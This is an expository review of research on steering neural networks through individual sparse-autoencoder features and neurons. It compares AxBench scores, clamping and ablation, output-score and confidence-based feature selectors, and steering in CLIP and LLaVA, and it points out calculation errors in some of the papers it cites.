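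It did find clear differences between models. The supervised ViT-B, trained on labelled images, scored 86 for clicking, while four foundation models of the same size, which learn general-purpose representations from much broader data, scored between 71 and 80. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of all, so feeling that you understand a unit evidently can't replace testing whether you do.

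Neither result shows which units matter inside a given model, because both compare averages between models. A less readable network may still depend heavily on its readable units.

### Measuring effects separately

All of the scores discussed so far use a unit's activations but not the weights that carry those activations forward to the output. Two units with identical activations on every input would get the same MIS and the same automated score, even if one had all its outgoing weights set to zero. Steering through that unit would do nothing. Improving the scoring pipeline cannot remove this limit, because a unit's activations don't contain information about its outgoing weights.

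Anyone who wants to use a unit therefore also needs to measure how changing it affects the model, using a measure that suits the task. For a classifier that may rely on the wrong part of an image, this could be the drop in accuracy on the affected class after ablating the unit. For a language model, it could be the change in the probabilities of particular words. Measuring the effect before filtering for readability, as the human study of vision transformers did, may be safer because the filter could discard a unit that matters.

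## How a model is steered through a single unit, and how success is measured

Researchers change a unit's activation in several ways, and the effect on the output depends partly on which one they choose.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest operation adds a multiple of feature $j$'s decoder direction, $d_j$, to the layer's activations $a$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, d_j, \qquad \alpha = s\, m_j$$

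Here $m_j$ is the feature's highest activation on a large sample of text, and $s$ is the steering factor. Multiplying by $m_j$ puts features on a common scale, since some normally reach much higher activations than others. In a language model, the addition usually happens at every token. The same formula works for a neuron or any other fixed direction.

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. As before, $c$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $a$. The difference $e = a - \hat a$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture. The researcher then replaces $c_j$ with $\alpha$, decodes the edited list $c'$, and adds the error back:

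$$a' = W_{\text{dec}}\,c' + b_{\text{dec}} + e = a + (\alpha - c_j)\, d_j$$

The second equality holds because the decoder is linear, so changing $c_j$ moves the reconstruction only along $d_j$. Clamping therefore adds a multiple of $d_j$ whose size depends on how active the feature already is. If the researcher leaves out $e$, the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and its output can change even when $\alpha$ equals $c_j$.

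Ablation is clamping with $\alpha = 0$, or with $\alpha$ equal to the feature's average activation. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 40 and the steering factor is 0.5, so that $\alpha = 20$. On three different tokens, the operations move the activations along $d_j$ by these amounts:

| Feature's activation on the token | Adding 20 | Clamping at 20 | Ablating to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
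| 0 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 5 | +20 | +15 | −5 |
| 30 | +20 | −10 | −30 |

Clamping lowers the feature on the third token, where it was already very active. Ablating to zero has no effect on the first token, where the feature is inactive, so ablation can only show what a feature does on inputs that activate it. Addition can introduce a concept into unrelated text.

### What happens as the steering factor rises

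*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example using Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models. The model continued the words "She saw a" while being steered through a feature that promotes the word "hair". With a low steering factor, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, and the feature had no visible effect. With a well-chosen factor, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. With a high factor, it wrote "hair" over and over.

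Some features have no useful middle range of steering factors. Arad and colleagues steered through another feature, which responds to the word "primary", and saw no effect at low or medium factors. At a high factor, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

The model probably breaks down at high factors because its later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering through features a controlled form of damage to the model, so measuring success requires checking for damage as well as for the intended effect.

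To measure the effect of steering a feature, Arad and colleagues count how often the steered text contains the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. They find these tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. If a feature promotes "hair", a text that only repeats that word gets a very high count, so they discard any steering factor that gives an average count above three in texts of up to 20 tokens. From the remaining factors, they choose the one with the highest ratio of count to perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. Perplexity alone could miss the repetition, because after several "hair"s another is easy to predict.

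An earlier study, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), measured this trade-off directly. It tested four language models on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. The researchers wrote 210 open-ended prompts, including the opening of a haiku and a request for a dad joke, that a model could answer well while mentioning the topic. They measured how often an intervention brought the topic into the text, and used a language model to rate how coherent the text remained. Because a factor of 2 can produce a small change with one method and a large change with another, they compared methods by how far each moved the activations.

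Editing through the logit lens worked better than editing through SAE features on these topics. All the methods that edit activations often made the text less coherent, and they did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. This result was discouraging because Bhalla and colleagues had chosen easy conditions to find an upper bound on how well the methods work.

### How AxBench scores steering

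*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a much larger test, covering two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, it samples 500 concepts from the feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. It pairs each concept with ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection of user requests, such as explaining natural selection. The model has to follow the instruction and work the concept into its answer, even if the two are unrelated.

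The model answers each of ten instructions under 14 steering factors, using up to 128 tokens per answer. The answers to five instructions determine the best factor for the concept, and the answers to the other five determine the final score. This prevents a method from scoring well just because one of the 14 factors happened to suit the test instructions.

The judge is GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. It rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

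- concept: how well the answer incorporates the concept
- instruction: how closely the answer relates to the instruction
- fluency: how natural the language is

Wu and colleagues ask for the three ratings separately because a judge that gave a single overall rating tended to ignore a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They included fluency because a model could otherwise succeed with disconnected words about the concept and the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

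$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. The difference is much larger when one rating is zero, because the overall score is then zero whatever the others are. An excellent answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer that consists of one repeated word also scores 0.

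Wu and colleagues print sample answers about natural selection for the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When a prompt asked for the concept, the model compared evolution to a sculptor at work, and the judge gave the answer 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. When they steered through an SAE feature with a factor of 4, the model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees, and the judge gave the answer 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

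The judge sometimes rates answers wrongly. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that got a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the concept closely or exactly. They also ran a small trial in which Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some questions, but they found no clear evidence that the judge favored one steering method over another. Such errors add noise to the scores but don't necessarily change the ranking of the methods.

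### The AxBench baselines

These are the average scores for the 9-billion-parameter model at layer 20:

| Method | What it does | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a request for the concept before the instruction | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.630 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 |
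| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with that description | 0.191 |

The SAE result is even weaker than its average of 0.191 suggests, because at least 81% of the answers scored zero. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the lowest overall score above zero is 1, which an answer gets for three ratings of 1. At least 54% of the prompted answers scored above zero, since no answer can score more than 2.

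Difference in means, a very simple method, also beat the SAE features. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues had a language model write them, and 144 examples cost less than one US cent per concept. An SAE's main advantage over such methods is that it finds its features without anyone naming the concepts first, and a benchmark that starts from a list of concepts does not measure this.

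The choice of operation also mattered. Averaged over the four layers, clamping scored 0.088, about half the 0.165 for addition. Wu and colleagues also tried a version of clamping that only ever raises the activation. It scored 0.090, so lowering the feature on tokens where it is already very active cannot be the main reason clamping does worse. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results with clamping on other features and labels.

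### Why prompting is hard to beat

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench gives prompting an advantage, because it measures how well a model follows an instruction to include a concept, and developers train chat models to follow instructions. The advantage also grows with model size. The prompting score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE features hardly changed.

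The prompt is also strong. Wu and colleagues have another language model write detailed directions, which tell the model to bring in the concept even where it seems out of place and may include examples.

Prompting also has an advantage because it uses the feature's description directly, and the judge checks the answer against the same description. If the description is wrong, prompting's score doesn't suffer, but steering through the feature produces text that doesn't match the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor SAE result. A low score on AxBench can therefore mean that the feature steers badly or that it steers well towards something its description does not mention.

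Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by replacing the descriptions. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature the tag whose posts activated it most reliably, kept the 50 best matches, and steered through those features. On several of the websites, the average score was close to the one AxBench reports for LoRA but below the one for prompting.

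The tags name simpler topics than Neuronpedia's descriptions do, and prompting also scored higher with them, so the results are not directly comparable. But steering almost matched prompting on the concept rating alone, which suggests wrong descriptions were a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen also say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper says it chose a strength for each concept, so the use of a single strength can't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose the strength more carefully, using 20 answers per setting where AxBench used five.

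Details of the set-up can also change the score a lot. Arad and colleagues ran AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model and, before filtering out any features, got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 at the same layers. It is therefore risky to compare steering scores from different papers, even when they use the same benchmark.

### Steering what a model sees

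Researchers edited units in image generators before they steered language models this way. Wu and colleagues trace the practice to work from 2016 that averaged a network's activations separately over images with and without an attribute, then used the difference to change generated pictures. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues edited units directly in a network that generates scenes. They identified which objects the units responded to, then switched small groups of units on or off. This added or removed objects such as trees and doors, and the rest of the scene adapted to the change.

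Image generators have a similar trade-off between steering effect and image quality. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes steering the generator UnCLIP from a blank white image. Ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisy pictures, while features from a modified SAE gave cleaner ones.

Adjusting a unit in a vision network can also change what a language model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested this on LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images. LLaVA passes an image through the vision encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and gives the resulting tokens to a language model. The researchers inserted an SAE after the encoder and set one feature to a fixed value on every image token, without changing the language model itself.

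In one example, LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. Raising the value of a feature that responds to pencils moved the poem from love and the colour white to the qualities of pencils, and finally to pencils alone. Negative values had the opposite effect. When a feature for knives was lowered on a photograph of a cutting board, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries.

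To measure the effect on many features, the researchers asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that activated the steered feature most. With the white image as input, the average similarity over 1,000 features rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. For comparison, ImageNet pictures had a similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random class names.

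The increase of 0.047 is 22% of the unsteered value and about 48% of the range between 0.185 and 0.283. The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the share of the range. The results were similar with 1,000 ordinary photographs and ten features, where similarity rose from 0.211 to 0.263. The researchers did not add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so some of the change in LLaVA's answers may come from lost information. But lost information would not push the answers towards the images of whichever feature they chose, so the steering effect is real.

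This experiment supports steering through SAE features but does not show that an interpretability score helps to choose them. The paper recommends the MonoSemanticity score for finding features that steer precisely, but the researchers used the first 1,000 features in the dictionary and reported no comparison of steering through high-scoring and low-scoring features.

The order of the features matters because a Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, so the early features tend to be broad. In another Matryoshka SAE, which the researchers trained on photographs of plants and animals, the average MonoSemanticity score was 0.06 in the first group of features and 0.24 in the last. The 1,000 features they steered may therefore have had lower scores than the rest of the dictionary. If so, the experiment is weak evidence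 that features can steer a model without especially high scores.

### How many units in CLIP can steer it

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the share of units that can steer CLIP at all. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a list of words and giving each word a probability. They used a list of 5,000 words. For each feature $f$, they raised its activation to 150 on every part of the image, a level beyond which nothing more changed, and compared the probabilities before and after:

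$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\bigl(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\bigr)^2$$

Here $I$ is the set of images, and $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ without and with steering. (The paper's formula omits the sum over words, but the sum is needed for the paper's reasoning to hold.) If steering moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, $S_f$ is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, $S_f$ is close to 0.1. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its score is above 0.1.

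In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The share was typically between 10% and 15% in the deeper layers, and it was similar for CLIP's own neurons. So most features and neurons had no concentrated effect on the output, even when steered as strongly as possible.

With a quarter of the units in the last layer, Joseph and colleagues could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words using SAE features and about 50 using neurons. But a quarter of the units means about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons, so each neuron reached more words on average. The SAE's advantage comes from the size of its dictionary, which is still useful to someone who needs at least one unit that steers towards a particular concept.

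A feature can be steerable without being interpretable. One feature promoted "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which are all related to helicopters, but $S_f$ would be just as high if it had promoted the same number of unrelated words. Joseph and colleagues did not compare $S_f$ with any interpretability score.

They then tried to make CLIP more accurate by ablating groups of features. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP had to classify gender, and the misleading cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue was the background, a picture of water or land onto which the dataset's makers had pasted the bird. In each layer, the researchers selected the features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it, and set them to zero. They judged the result mainly by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy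 on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Best result without harming overall accuracy | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Best result when other groups could lose up to 4% | 86.7% | 36.6% |

The improvements in the second row are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images, which would make the gain six images. That gain is also the best result from nearly 60 combinations of layer and SAE, so some of it may be luck, although CelebA accuracy improved in every layer with at least one SAE. The third row shows larger gains, but the model's accuracy on its weakest Waterbirds group was still below chance.

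Ablating random features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because most features are inactive on any given image and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. The comparison with CLIP's own neurons is more informative. Ablating neurons that Joseph and colleagues selected in the same way made no difference on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.6%.

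The method worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an image and CLIP classifies the picture by the word. Joseph and colleagues found features that were more active on images with added text, included others with similar directions, and ablated all 495 of them, about 1% of the dictionary. This cost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input:

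| Accuracy under attack | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Ablating SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both together | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, ablation beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three test sets, and by one point. The clearest gain came from using both methods on the third set. They are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes how CLIP processes text, while ablation changes how it processes images.

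Other work on CLIP also edits many features at once. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trained a separate SAE for each dataset, with 128 features active at a time, and used it to adjust CLIP's final layer. With a large CLIP model, classification accuracy rose on all three datasets tested, though by less than with a smaller one. Such results show that SAE features can be useful for changing a vision model, but they provide little evidence about any single feature. Joseph and colleagues chose their features by comparing activations on images with and without the cue, which requires labelled images but no interpretability score.

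## Whether the interpretability score picks out the units that steer

None of the steering experiments described so far used an interpretability score to choose units. A direct test would score many units, steer the model with each one, and check whether the better-scoring units steer better. The evidence from such tests comes from language models.

### Comparing whole SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on middle layers of three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each model had five types of SAE at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active features per token to about 820. Every SAE had about 16,000 features.

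To score a feature's interpretability, they gave a judge its description and 14 short passages. Four came from places where the feature was active and ten from random places. The judge had to pick out the passages that activated the feature, and the score is the share of passages it classified correctly. To score steering, they followed the AxBench procedure with six steering factors. They averaged each score over 100 random features from each SAE.

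They compared the two averages with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{agreeing pairs} + \text{disagreeing pairs}}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298. The share of agreeing pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, or about 65%, so always picking the more readable of two SAEs would give the better one for steering about two times in three, compared with half the time when picking at random.

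The correlation was much stronger among sparse SAEs:

| Active features per token | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| about 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| about 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| about 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| about 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the intervals are wide, and only the first one clearly excludes zero. Each row also mixes three models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between models.

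The six rows average 0.17, well below the overall 0.298, and the interval for that average includes zero. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall correlation. Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations more accurately tend to be less readable (τ of about −0.4) and to steer slightly worse (about −0.2). Denser SAEs usually reconstruct better, which fits this explanation. If it is right, checking how many features are active at once could give someone choosing between SAEs much of the information in the interpretability score.

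These correlations treat each SAE as a single data point. SAEs with more readable features could steer better on average even if the most readable features within each SAE steered worst. An engineer usually has one SAE and has to choose among its features, and the 0.298 correlation is only indirect evidence about which ones to choose.

### Choosing single features by their score

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in the appendices of the same paper. For each SAE, they steered with only the 10% of evaluated features that had the highest interpretability scores, and compared the result with the average over all evaluated features. That average is the right baseline because it is what choosing features at random would achieve in the long run.

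Choosing units by their interpretability scores lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Steering improved in only four of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison, so the interpretability score may be useless for this purpose rather than harmful, but there is no sign that it helps.

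Plots of individual features support the same conclusion. Features with high interpretability scores had steering effects ranging from none to strong, and the quarter of features that steered best had interpretability scores across almost the full range. Qwen was a partial exception, since its very best steering features also tended to be interpretable.

Noise in the scores could hide a real relation. With 14 passages, a single mistake by the judge moves a feature's score by 0.07. A similar detection score for Pythia-160M had a reliability of 0.18 when the passages changed. If the scores here were equally unreliable, even a perfect relation between true interpretability and steering would produce a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.18}$, or about 0.42. Averaging over 100 features removes much of this noise, which may be one reason the comparison of whole SAEs found a relation and the comparison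 of features did not. A hidden relation would matter more for theory than for practice, because an engineer would have to choose features using the same noisy scores.

Some of the paper's examples show a different problem with the steering score. One feature, described as "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions", had an interpretability score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0. Another, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32, which is very high for an SAE feature. When Wang and colleagues used this second feature to steer the model, the model wrote about a cosmetics shop planning to open a new branch.

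Almost any text contains words for actions or processes, so a judge would probably find this concept in unsteered text too. AxBench does not subtract the score of an unsteered answer, so a feature with a vague description can get a high steering score with little or no steering. Vague descriptions also predict activations poorly, which lowers the feature's interpretability score. Wang and colleagues call this feature moderately interpretable, but a judge who said that no passage activated it would score 0.71 if all ten random passages were inactive. Vague descriptions could therefore make readable features look worse at steering than they are.

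The opposite error also occurs. A feature for "terms related to differentiation in mathematical contexts" had an interpretability score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0, yet steering with it made the model write about "Math and Science". The feature changed the topic, but not precisely enough to match its description.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues propose a reason why readable features often steer badly. They distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output, and they score each feature on both roles.

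Both scores use the list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most, according to the logit lens. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that activate the feature and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10. They then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

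$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is very close to 1 for any word the model is at all likely to write. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of one promoted word.

The "primary" feature, which made the model repeat "school", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature, which produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. An automated interpretability score would probably favor the "primary" feature, because its activations are easy to predict.

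Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

One reason is that a model has to predict the next word, which is rarely the same as the word it just read. A feature that is active on "primary" helps later layers predict what usually follows that word, such as "school". Making the model write "primary" again would be of little use for this task.

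The few features with high input and output scores often behave this way too. One of them promotes "contact" most strongly and "lenses" less strongly, and steering through it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Steering through another, which promotes "long", made the model write "term". Arad and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the words the model produced occur next to the feature's top token in ordinary text. For features with high input scores, the two occurred together much more often than expected by chance, whatever the output score. A high output score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will steer towards the concept it seems to represent.

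But the input score is not an interpretability score. A feature that is active throughout texts about political protest could be easy to understand and still have a low input score, because its activation might peak on many different words. Arad and colleagues show that a feature that detects a word usually doesn't also promote it, but they did not compare steering with how well descriptions predict activations. They cite a 2024 study by Gonçalo Paulo and others, in which the quality of automated descriptions had a weak negative correlation with features' causal effects.

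### How much the output score helps

Removing features with low output scores improved steering. Without a filter, texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words that the steered feature promotes. With a minimum output score of 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this result is close to circular, because the output score measures whether the feature promotes certain words and the test counts the same words.

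AxBench is a fairer test, because it judges the text against the feature's description. Arad and colleagues ran it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Compared with no filtering, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement because it compares its filtered results with the lower scores in the original AxBench paper.

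The paper also compares the filtered score of 0.546 with the 0.602 that AxBench reports for LoRA, and concludes that well-chosen features are competitive with supervised methods. This comparison favors the features, because LoRA's score is an average over all the concepts in the benchmark, while the filtered score covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter. A user who needs a particular concept cannot drop it, even if its feature steers badly.

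The two papers also seem to combine the ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. According to their appendix, Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose that of two fluent answers, one fully includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but omits the concept. Each answer scores 0 under the AxBench method, so their average is 0. Under the other method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. This may be why Arad and colleagues got higher scores even before filtering, although they also used different instructions and a different judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference in method doesn't affect their comparison between filtered and unfiltered features, because they scored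 both the same way.

Calculating an output score took about six seconds per feature on one graphics card, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day. The calculation requires no examples of the concept and no description.

### Choosing features by the change in confidence

Wang and colleagues propose a selector that does not even need a list of promoted tokens. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next word. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest probabilities in the model's prediction, then

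$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}$$

They use $k = 1$, so $C_1$ depends only on the probability of the most likely word. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.11, and $\Delta C_1$ is −1.50. $\Delta C_1$ is negative when the model becomes more certain and positive when it becomes less certain. They consider features from both extremes, since a value near zero suggests that the feature hardly affects the prediction.

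The selector does not measure what the feature steers towards. A feature that made the model almost certain to write "the" would also get an extreme value. Someone still has to read the feature's description or some steered text to find out whether the feature is useful.

These are the average steering scores under each way of choosing features. The second row averages the results for the five types of SAE.

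| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluated features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Top 10% by interpretability | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selectors that measure an effect on the output did far better than the interpretability score. Wang and colleagues report that their selector improves on the output score by 52.52%, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The 2025 preprint of their paper includes the same table and claim.

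In the paper's charts, the new selector improves on using all features by 146%, 133% and 104%, and the output score improves on it by 75%, 70% and 80%. The differences average exactly 52.52 percentage points, which matches the larger number. That number is therefore a percentage of the score without any selection, and the improvement over the output score itself is about 30%.

Even the 30% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues took several small groups of features from the two ends of their ranking, some with only one to five features per end, steered with each group, and kept the best one for each SAE. They don't describe using separate data to choose it. The best of several small groups will usually beat the overall average by luck, so even a random ranking would seem to help under this procedure. They also tested the output score with groups of the same size, but the paper doesn't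 make clear whether they kept the best group there too. The output score still did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type.

The paper concludes that interpretability stops mattering among the features that steer best. After selection, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The preprint used the percentage gain from selection instead of the final score and found a correlation of −0.07. Using percentage gain biases the correlation slightly towards negative values, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better to begin with.

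Neither correlation tests the conclusion, because both use the average interpretability score of 100 random features from the SAE, not the scores of the few features Wang and colleagues selected. The results show that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best features steer. Among the features that steer strongly, the more interpretable ones might still be more reliable or more precise.

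All of these SAEs also come from the middle of their models, where Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores. In late layers, more features affect the output directly, so the relation might be different there.

### Activity and effect in ordinary neurons

A comparison on ordinary neurons also found that activity is a poor guide to effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking neurons by importance in five language models. For each method, the researchers ablated the lowest-ranked 30% of neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They then did the same with the highest-ranked 30%. With a good ranking, ablating the lowest-ranked neurons should do little damage and ablating the highest-ranked should do a lot.

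These are some of the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Damage is the model's perplexity after ablation, so lower is better here. Stability is the rank correlation between a ranking based on eight text samples and one based on 128.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity after ablating the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weights multiplied by activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
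| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The last three rows use attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. Average activation and Wanda each gave almost the same ranking whichever sample of text was used, but the neurons they ranked lowest were essential. Attribution's rankings varied more between samples but were far more accurate. Making an interpretability score more repeatable would therefore not be enough to make it useful for steering.

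The comparison bears only indirectly on steering. Eswar and colleagues removed a third of the network's neurons at once, whereas steering changes a single unit. They also did not test interpretability scores or SAE features.

### Better labels or better features

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and steered almost as well as LoRA on several of the websites. Their matching relies mainly on where a feature is active, so the result is evidence that activations can be a good guide after all.

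For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share exceeds some threshold, they count this as a prediction that the post has a given tag. They then compare the predictions with the tags that users actually chose:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one with the highest $F$.

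This is close to an interpretability score, since it measures how well a label predicts a feature's activations. But the labels come from people describing their own posts, not from a language model looking at the feature's top-activating examples. It also penalizes features that miss many relevant posts, which most automated scores don't do.

The full procedure also removes features with output scores below 0.001. When Jørgensen and Hansen skipped this step, the steering scores fell only modestly. They found this surprising, because a feature can be active on a topic without making the model write about it.

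The result conflicts less with the work of Arad and colleagues than it seems to. On AxBench, they also gained fairly little from a threshold of 0.001, and their largest gain at layer 20 came from a threshold of 0.1. The matching procedure may also remove some of the features that a strict filter would. A feature must be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens to predict a tag, so a feature that responds to a single word, such as "primary", would rarely qualify. The procedure favors features that stay active throughout a text about a topic, which may be the ones that can keep a model on that topic.

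The improvement could come from better features or from better labels, since a correct label lets the judge recognise what a feature does. There is evidence for both. The near-match with prompting on the concept rating suggests better labels. But the new labels being easier for the judge to understand cannot be the whole explanation, because that would have raised prompting's ratings too.

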